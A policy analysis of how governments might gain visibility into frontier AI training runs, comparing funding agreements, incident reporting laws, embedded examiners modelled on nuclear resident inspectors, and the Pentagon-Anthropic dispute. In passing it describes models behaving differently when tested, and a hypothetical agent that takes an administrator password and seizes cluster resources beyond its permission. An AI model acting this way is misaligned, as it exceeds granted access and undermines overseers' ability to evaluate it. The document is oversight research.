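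Other evidence makes the account plausible. In July, the Congressional Research Service referred to the administration's "requiring Anthropic to suspend access" to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so officials had already held back at least one model. In October, Conner's article called the framework a de facto licensing system. Two days before the Axios report, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) said that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, would in effect formalise what the administration already does. None of this confirms how many models officials have stopped.

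If VandeHei is right, the review is voluntary mainly on paper, and officials know much more about unreleased models than the order alone suggests. The common criticism that developers might decline to take part would then matter less. Another common criticism, the lack of outside checks on the NSA, would matter more, because the agency's private judgement could keep a product off the market.

Information can also reach the government directly from developers. VandeHei reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's model-testing body, that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, and it is unclear whether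 all of them did. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, reported that the agency was considering tighter restrictions.

The companies reported a research result because they judged it dangerous, although no breach had occurred and no release was due. Officials learned about the capability months before the public did. Neither the Pentagon's 72-hour clause nor CIRCIA would have required such a report. Reporting depended entirely on the companies' judgement, so a developer that was less worried, or more afraid of being told to stop, could have kept quiet.

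Congress may replace this informal system with a statutory one. Hashim and colleagues describe three serious bills: the MONITOR Act, a revised FRONTIER Act from Representative Lori Trahan, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, with the power to block dangerous ones.

### Proposals to put examiners inside developers

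A test just before release can miss problems that arise earlier. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, gives three general reasons to look inside the company:

- Some of the worst risks come from models that the developer uses internally, for example one that corrupts the training of its successor.
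- Many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs.
- A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

Apollo has a stake in the answer, since it has taken steps towards becoming an embedded evaluator. But the Hugging Face case supports Apollo's argument, because OpenAI found the likely causes in its own training records.

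*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper from November with no named author, proposes embedding a dedicated team of federal examiners at each company that develops the most advanced models. The examiners would have "full access" to facilities and models and would review safeguards during a model's development. They would check whether the safeguards matched the model's risks and protected it from theft, combining a security inspection with a capability test. They would examine only national security matters, not content moderation or business decisions. The paper also calls for a published scale of AI hazards, modelled on the government's categories for nuclear facilities and its biosafety levels for laboratories, to give examiners a standard to apply.

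The short paper omits much that a developer would want to know, including the team's size, which records it could read and what the government could do with its findings. *The Frontier Scenario*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives some of these details for a fictional company, Unicorn AI. The company's resident team has 10 to 12 people and is modeled on the Federal Reserve supervisors who work inside the largest banks. The team can read the company's own test results and its records of who raised which concern with whom. It does not approve research plans or sit in on product decisions.

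In the scenario, the residents notice that a safety evaluation now takes two weeks instead of six, and they know to ask why. A visiting inspector could read the same report without realising that anything had changed.

A separate federal team tests each new model before Unicorn may use it internally. Unicorn gives 45 days' notice, and the testers then have 30 days with a version that lacks the usual safety training, to see what the model can do. Unicorn also reports each quarter how much of its research it has automated, including the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work. The residents submit their own estimates, and a large difference between the two would suggest a problem. This is the clearest proposal for showing a government how a developer uses its models internally, although it is only an illustration and nobody has tried it.

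The second kind of proposal relies on private evaluators. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow the pace of improvement. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists five of these principles, the third of which is embedded evaluators with "employee-like access".

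Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that other developers have made similar commitments covering training, evaluation and deployment. Separately, signatories of the White House accord have agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that evaluators work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The evaluators would first assess how the developer monitors its own AI agents, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models behave as intended. A government would learn only what the evaluators published unless a law or contract entitled it to more.

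The main doubt about private evaluators is whether they are independent. A company that invites them in can also limit their resources or ignore their findings, and Apollo concedes that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" under those conditions. Political trust is also a problem. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a long-standing concern about AI risk.

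The order and the two kinds of examiner would provide different information:

| | Review under Order 14409 | Resident federal examiners | Private embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a training run | Only if the developer asks about an unfinished model | Yes, during the run | Yes, but officials might not hear of it |
| Computing scale | Only if the developer answers questions about it | Probably, through access to facilities | Possibly, through access to training |
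| Training data | Only if the developer answers questions about it | Unclear | Possibly, through access to training |
| Weights and checkpoints | Use of the finished model, and perhaps a copy | How the developer guards them, and perhaps use of them | Possibly how the developer guards them |
| Capability and safety results | Cyber capabilities, from the government's own tests | Yes, across several kinds of risk | Yes, with a focus on behaviour |
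| Internal use | No | Probably | Yes, as a main subject |
| Depends on public security funding? | No | No | No |

The last column shows what the evaluators themselves could see, which may be much more than they are free to publish.

### How resident inspectors work at nuclear plants

Government inspectors at US nuclear power plants have long had the same access as employees. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began posting resident inspectors to plants in 1978 and extended the programme to every operating site after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. It has normally kept at least two inspectors at each site. President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations in May 2025, so some of these details may have changed.

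The inspectors' rights come from section 50.70 of Title 10 of the federal regulations, which applies to any company with a reactor licence. The company must open its premises, records and activities to inspection. It must give resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", if they follow the site's security and radiation rules. It must also give them a free office, and its staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector is on the way. At an AI developer, a similar rule might forbid the security team from telling researchers that an examiner had opened their training logs.

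The inspector typically starts the day in the control room, reading the overnight logs and asking the operators about anything unusual. The inspector then attends the plant's morning planning meeting and reviews new entries in the corrective action programme, the company's list of problems at the plant. Spot checks follow, such as tracing the pipes of a cooling system to confirm that every valve is in the right position, or watching a crew test an emergency generator. Some checks take place at night or at weekends. Specialists from a regional office visit to inspect areas that need more expertise. The NRC publishes regular inspection reports but withholds the details of security weaknesses.

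When an inspector reads the company's own list of problems, no one has to set a threshold for reporting near misses. The company keeps the full list for its own purposes, and the inspector decides which entries deserve attention. An AI examiner could do the same with a developer's log of cases in which a model tried to get around a limit in training.

Resident inspectors take their concerns to the NRC's regional office. They cannot shut down a reactor on their own authority, but the NRC can order a shutdown if the company will not act.

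### When resident inspectors missed the problem

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel on top of the reactor. Only a thin stainless-steel lining still held back the high-pressure coolant. GAO investigated and reported in 2004 that NRC inspectors had known of signs of leaks and corrosion but had not recognised their importance or fully passed the information on. The NRC had also regarded the plant's owner as a good performer, so it had inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions.

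The inspectors had access to what they needed but did not understand what the signs meant. AI examiners could easily have the same problem. OpenAI's own staff let the hacking evaluation continue after the first warning sign in June, and an examiner working alongside them might well have agreed.

Officials can also trust a company too much. In March 2007, the NRC received a tip that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC had inspectors on site throughout, but it referred the tip to the plant's owner, which reported that it could not substantiate the claim. Six months later, a television station obtained a guard's video of his sleeping colleagues.

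The NRC tries to keep resident inspectors from getting too close to the companies they inspect by moving them to another site, traditionally after seven years at most, and by barring them from owning shares in those companies. Bank supervision, the model for the Unicorn AI scenario, has had similar trouble. A review that the New York Fed commissioned after the 2008 financial crisis found that its supervisors had been too deferential to the banks.

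Seven years would be a very long posting at an AI developer, where an examiner might see many generations of models. A shorter limit would reduce the risk of examiners growing too close to the developer, but it would remove them soon after they had learned which evaluations were rigorous. Salaries may be a bigger threat to independence, since a developer could offer an able examiner far more than the government pays. Requiring examiners to wait before joining a company they had inspected would help, but it might make the job harder to fill. In the Unicorn scenario, 12 companies fall under the regime, so teams of 10 to 12 at each would require 120 to 144 people with scarce skills.

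### Licences, contracts and who pays

Nuclear inspectors can stay at a plant because the plant needs a licence to operate. Frontier developers need no federal licence to train a model, and Order 14409 does not authorise one. A government would therefore need a new statute or the companies' consent to place resident examiners at every leading developer.

The Pentagon's practice suggests how a funding agreement could give the government direct access without new legislation. The Defense Contract Management Agency stations staff inside contractors' manufacturing plants, an arrangement the November framework paper also cites as a model. The staff have access because standard contract clauses let the government inspect the goods it is buying while the contractor makes them. An agency that paid for a developer's security could negotiate a similar right.

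A contract gives the agency access only to what it covers. If the agency paid only for better protection of model weights, its staff would have no right to read a safety evaluation. To get the kind of access that nuclear inspectors have, the agency would also need the developer to agree to open its training records and test results. A developer with plenty of its own money could decide that no security subsidy was worth that.

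Nuclear plants cannot opt out of oversight by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which recovers nearly all of its budget through fees on the companies it regulates. A similar fee on frontier AI developers could fund resident examiners without any public security money, and a company could not avoid the examiners by turning down a grant.

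## What each set of duties would reveal about one training run

A frontier developer could be subject to several of these regimes at once, and the easiest way to compare them is to follow a single training run. The developer, run and incidents below are invented, but the rules are real or proposed.

The run starts in 2027 and lasts 100 days. It uses a 100,000-chip cluster like the one described in the section on security assessments, and performs about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The developer saves a checkpoint every day. A federal agency helps pay to secure the cluster, under an agreement that copies the Pentagon's 72-hour clause and treats the weights, including every checkpoint, as protected information. The agreement also requires a security assessment every three years, as CMMC does.

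The developer has a facility clearance for a small classified project in another building, and it sells its models in the United States and Europe. CIRCIA's final rule has taken effect and matches the 2024 proposal.

### If nothing goes wrong

Officials would get much of their information before day 1. To agree on a price for protecting the cluster, the agency has to know where it is, roughly how large it is and when the developer will switch it on. These details reveal the maximum scale of any training there, but not what the developer plans to train.

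These duties would produce little information during the run. The 72-hour clause and CIRCIA require nothing unless there is an incident. If the start date is unrelated to the inspection schedule, an assessment held every three years has about a 9% chance of falling within a 100-day run, and a yearly statement of compliance has about a 27% chance. At its 2025 pace, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) would have about a 10% chance of reviewing the developer during the run, and its reviewers would focus on the other building.

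California would receive at least one quarterly summary about internal use, but it would cover this model only if the developer had already assessed the risks of using the model internally.

The European Commission would probably learn of the run sooner than most American officials. The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has passed, or will pass, 10<sup>25</sup> operations of training. This run would pass that mark on day 3, so the notice would be due no later than day 17. The duty applies whether or not anyone subsidises the developer's security.

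The American review under Executive Order 14409 would come much later. If the developer took part and planned to give the model to trusted partners on day 160, officials could start testing it on day 130, a month after training ended.

### If an intruder steals a checkpoint

Now suppose that on the morning of day 41 the security team discovers that somebody has used an engineer's stolen password to copy a checkpoint from a storage server. The developer keeps the run going. These are the main dates:

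| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| 41 | The developer discovers the theft. If it suspects a foreign spy, it must promptly tell the FBI because it has a facility clearance |
| 44 | Reports are due under the funding agreement and CIRCIA |
| 45 | CISA must have made its report available to other federal agencies |
| 46 | A report is due to the EU's AI Office, if the AI Act covers a model that is still in training |
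| 100 | The run ends |
| 134 | The developer may delete the images it kept under the funding agreement |
| 774 | The developer may delete the data it kept for CIRCIA, if it owed no further reports after day 44 |

California and New York would receive no incident report unless the theft led to someone's death or injury.

The reports would show that the cluster exists, where it is and that a thief took weights from it. The forensic images could show much more. If the server held all 40 checkpoints saved so far, investigators with an image of it could run each one to see how the model's abilities had developed. Officials could request the image as late as day 134, but it would only cover training up to day 41, so they would learn nothing from it about the last 60 days of training.

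The reports might also be late. In GAO's audit of Pentagon contractors, a fifth of reports arrived more than 20 days after discovery, which here would mean after day 61. Because the Department of Defense counts the 90 days from the report, not the discovery, a developer that reported on day 62 would have to keep its images until day 152.

The 72-hour clause leaves all other reporting duties in place, so the developer would have to report the same theft several times. *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (Healey, 2026) cites a federal count of 13 forms and 10 websites for incident reporting. Only three of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements accept another agency's form.

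### If the developer's own agent breaks its limits

Suppose instead that on day 41 the developer tests the latest checkpoint as a coding agent and asks it to speed up the program that feeds data to the chips. The agent lacks permission to change the program. It finds an administrator's password in a log, takes control of the software that schedules work on the cluster, and gives its own task more chips. Staff notice within hours, stop the agent and pause the run for a week, so training now ends on day 107.

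The funding agreement would again require a report by day 44, because the 72-hour clause applies regardless of who caused the incident and the scheduling software is part of the covered cluster. CIRCIA is harder to apply because, although the lost week might count as a disruption of the developer's business, it is unclear whether an agent that the developer started can act "without lawful authority".

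The clearance rules would probably require nothing, since no spy or saboteur was involved. California and New York would probably receive no incident report either, because the agent hurt nobody and did not try to deceive its developer. Lawyers would disagree about whether EU rules required a report, as they did after the Hugging Face break-in.

NIST, NSA and CISA ask for the most information in their voluntary October guidance. Hoefer notes that they ask developers to reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and write an after-action report. The agencies also advise developers to check and strengthen containment before letting agents resume work, which is a good reason for the week's pause. If the developer shared its findings, officials might learn which training tasks had rewarded the agent for getting around restrictions.

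All this assumes the developer notices quickly. In July 2026, an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. According to Hoefer, Anthropic did not detect it until late September and told the police in early October. If staff in the example took 60 days to notice what the agent had done, they would discover it on day 101, and the 72 hours would begin then. Without a pause, the run would have ended on day 100.

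### The regimes compared

In the table below, "routine" means officials would receive the information even without an incident, and "incident" means they would receive it only after one. The weights column covers access to the weights themselves and information about where they are, how the developer guards them and whether anyone has stolen them.

| Regime | Run exists | Computing scale | Training data | Weights | Test results | Internal use |
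|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report under the 72-hour clause | Incident, perhaps | No | No | Incident | No | No |
| Forensic images under the same clause | Incident | Incident | Incident, in part | Incident, perhaps with a copy | Incident, in part | Incident, perhaps |
| CIRCIA report | Incident | Incident, perhaps | No | Incident | Incident, perhaps | No |
| Security assessment of the cluster | Routine | Routine, in part | No | Routine | No | No |
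| Facility clearance, with the run at a commercial site | No | No | No | Incident, if espionage is suspected | No | No |
| Unclassified run inside an accredited site | Routine | Routine, in part | No | Routine | No | No |
| California's law | No | No | No | Incident, if someone is hurt | Routine, perhaps | Routine, in part |
| EU notification and incident report | Routine | Routine, in part | Incident, perhaps | Incident | Incident, perhaps | Incident, perhaps |
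| Review under Order 14409 | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps | Routine, for the finished model | Routine, for cyber capabilities | No |
| Resident federal examiners (proposed) | Routine | Routine, probably | Unclear | Routine | Routine | Routine, probably |

Four choices explain most of these differences: which systems the rules cover, whether information arrives on a schedule or after an incident, whether inspectors check only the security controls or also read the content they protect, and how officials may use what they learn.

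### Why protecting weights can bring in the training cluster

Most government contracts don't affect a developer's training cluster, because the developer can move the protected information into an enclave. It can't do that with the weights of a model in training, because training repeatedly adjusts those weights in the memory of the cluster's chips. An agreement that covers every system holding the weights therefore covers the whole cluster.

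Small changes in the wording could undo this. If the agreement protected only the "finished weights", it would cover nothing on day 41, because the finished weights would not exist until day 100. A developer might prefer that wording, but the agency should refuse it, since a checkpoint stolen on day 95 could be almost as useful to a thief as the final model. An agreement that paid only for guards and fences might cover the building but none of the computers in it. An agreement to provide free threat intelligence might not cover any systems.

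A contract that paid for the training itself would also cover the cluster, and section 1513 of the 2026 defence law might if the run reused code from a model that the Pentagon had acquired. But these cases are exceptions, whereas any agreement that protects weights during training has to cover the cluster.

Routine assessments of the cluster would still show officials little of what happens on it. After an incident, the agency could request images of any affected part of the cluster, which could give officials much more detailed information about the training run.

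### Schedules, content and reuse

To inspect every 100-day run at least once, an agency would have to inspect at least every 100 days, more than ten times as often as CMMC requires. It could also rely on less formal contact. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, distinguishes formal incident reports from information sharing, which is generally continuous and goes in both directions. The agency might learn more from a weekly call between security teams than from a yearly inspection, but only if the developer were willing to share information.

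Inspectors who arrive during the run could examine controls or content. On day 20, an inspector of controls might ask for the list of staff who can read the checkpoints and test whether a former employee's account still works. An inspector of content might ask why the model's score on a hacking test had doubled since day 15. The distinction is harder to maintain after an incident like the agent's, because investigators can't explain it from security records alone.

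Two agencies that receive the same facts can face different limits on reusing them. Suppose both reports due on day 44 mention that the stolen checkpoint could find unknown software flaws. The copied Pentagon clause would let officials use that information for any lawful government purpose, unless another law prevented it. CIRCIA would not let them use it just to track the developer's progress.

The report could also affect the developer's standing as a contractor. The Department of Defense instructs its contracting officers to consult the department's cybersecurity staff after an incident and to consider the incident as part of an overall assessment of compliance. A report can therefore prompt officials to look for evidence of poor security.

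### The case for wider use

Supporters of wider use can point out that governments have few independent sources of information about AI development. GovAI says the public learned of recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies, victims and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already require incident reports. At an event on the summer's containment failures, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, called voluntary company reports insufficient and asked for mandatory reporting with the ability to investigate.

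*Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. A security inspector may be one of the few outsiders with a reason to visit while the model is still in training.

*Radical Optionality* argues that governments should secure access to the information they would need before they decide how to regulate AI, and that this would place only a negligible burden on companies. Inspectors who already visit a cluster could report its size and the dates of its runs with very little extra work. But some of what governments want to know concerns a developer's internal work. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends giving governments more visibility into automated AI research. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, similarly argues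 that safeguards should cover risky uses of advanced models out of public view.

The funding agency also needs some information about a model's capabilities, because it can't sensibly decide whether the model needs protection from criminals or from the most skilled state hackers without knowing what a thief could do with it. If a rule kept all test results from the agency, the agency would have to guess how much security to buy.

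Healey thinks a report's purpose should determine its deadline and contents, which points to a weakness in this case. A company writes a 72-hour report to help deal with an intruder, so the report is unlikely to be a good guide to a model's abilities. Security assessments also reveal little about test results or internal use.

### The case for a firewall

A firewall here is a rule that keeps information collected for security away from officials who want it for other purposes. One reason for such a rule is to protect trade secrets. The images from day 41 might contain training code and records of failed experiments, which could save a competitor months of work if leaked.

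Sharing can also create new targets for spies. Every office that received the server image would hold a copy of the model 40% of the way through training, and a hacker who could not get into the cluster might try the least secure of those offices instead. The government would have paid to protect the weights while adding places where someone could steal them.

Developers may also be less candid in their reports if officials can use them against the company, as CIRCIA's supporters argue. Hoefer adds that a detailed report could show plaintiffs and prosecutors what a company knew and when.

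Access can also give officials leverage. An agency that can delay an accreditation, repeat an inspection or withhold a warning about hackers can pressure a developer over something unrelated. The developer might give in even if no one makes an explicit threat.

A complete firewall would be hard to defend, though. If investigators found that the stolen checkpoint could give working instructions for a biological weapon, they would need to warn other officials. The firewall could include an exception like CIRCIA's for specific threats of death or serious harm. An exception for anything related to "national security" would be too broad, because officials could apply it to almost any information about a frontier model.

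### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how quickly trust between a government and a developer can break down. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), DCSA had given Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

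On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until the 27th to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk.

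Two courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. On 27 August, a California court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of the company under a 2018 supply chain law, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

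The dispute offers some support for wider access. The government argued that Claude might contain restrictions "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic's lawyer replied that the company could not alter its tools without the military's permission. The 18 months of vetting had not settled the question, because that would have required officials to study the model itself.

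But more access might not have restored trust. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so the worry about hidden restrictions applied to every developer. It also backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly access a model after delivery. The court found that "trust" was the only remaining factor specific to Anthropic. Training records also would not have settled the underlying disagreement over who decides how the military may use a model.

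For developers, the dispute mainly shows how much leverage the government has over them. A disagreement over two contract terms led to an order cutting Anthropic off from all federal business. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the appeals ruling puts US companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. A developer that also relied on the government to protect its weights would have even more to lose.

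In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon's position on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. He argues that the California court gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses. The government depends on developers too. In May, it was defending the designation in court while working out how to adopt Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

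The dispute is much weaker evidence that officials would misuse inspectors' findings. According to the California court, the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and the arguments were about control of the model and trust in the company, not a failed inspection or a breach report.

### Terms for a funding agreement

An agency and a developer could write either approach into their agreement. For wider oversight, they could borrow from *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025). The proposal would require developers to write a "national security case" for each system before deployment and to report, within 24 hours of discovery, any event that weakened a claim in it. It would also give a government agency the power to obtain the information it needs to investigate. If a funding agreement required the security case before training began,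 a notice would be due on day 42 in the example.

The main terms might look like this:

| Subject | To inform wider oversight | To keep a firewall |
|---|---|---|
| Covered systems | Every system that trains, tests or runs the model, and the records of its tests | Every system that stores, processes or transmits the weights, including checkpoints |
| Routine reports | Each quarter, the developer lists current and planned runs, their computing power and the main test results | Before each run, an assessor certifies the security of the covered systems |
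| Incident reports | Within 24 hours, for any event that weakens the security case, including near misses | Within 72 hours, for an actual or potential compromise of a covered system |
| What inspectors may read | Security records, test results, training records and agent transcripts | Security records, with code names in place of project names |
| Forensic access | Investigators may copy the weights and test the model | Investigators work at the developer's site, take no weights and study only the incident's cause and extent |
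| Who may use the information | Named offices that evaluate or regulate AI | The agency's security staff, with an exception for specific threats of death or serious harm |

The firewall terms would need an extra provision for incidents caused by the developer's own agents, because investigators would need transcripts and training records to find the cause. This provision could draw on GovAI's proposal for independent investigations. An outside team could read the records and report the cause and the repairs to the agency, but leave the underlying material at the developer's site.

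Combining the two approaches would probably work best. The agency could keep the firewall around everything that inspectors and investigators collect, and negotiate a separate right for a named office to receive test results on a fixed schedule. That office would get information designed for its purpose, and the developer would know before accepting the money what it would have to disclose.

Under either set of terms, the agreement should bar the government from withdrawing security funding or threat warnings because the developer refuses to sell it a model or change the terms of use. This would give the developer some protection from pressure by the funding agency, but it would not stop the Pentagon from using its statutory powers to exclude a supplier. A court might award damages if officials broke the firewall, but the officials would still know what they had read. The developer's most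 reliable protection would be the term that keeps the weights and training records on its own premises.
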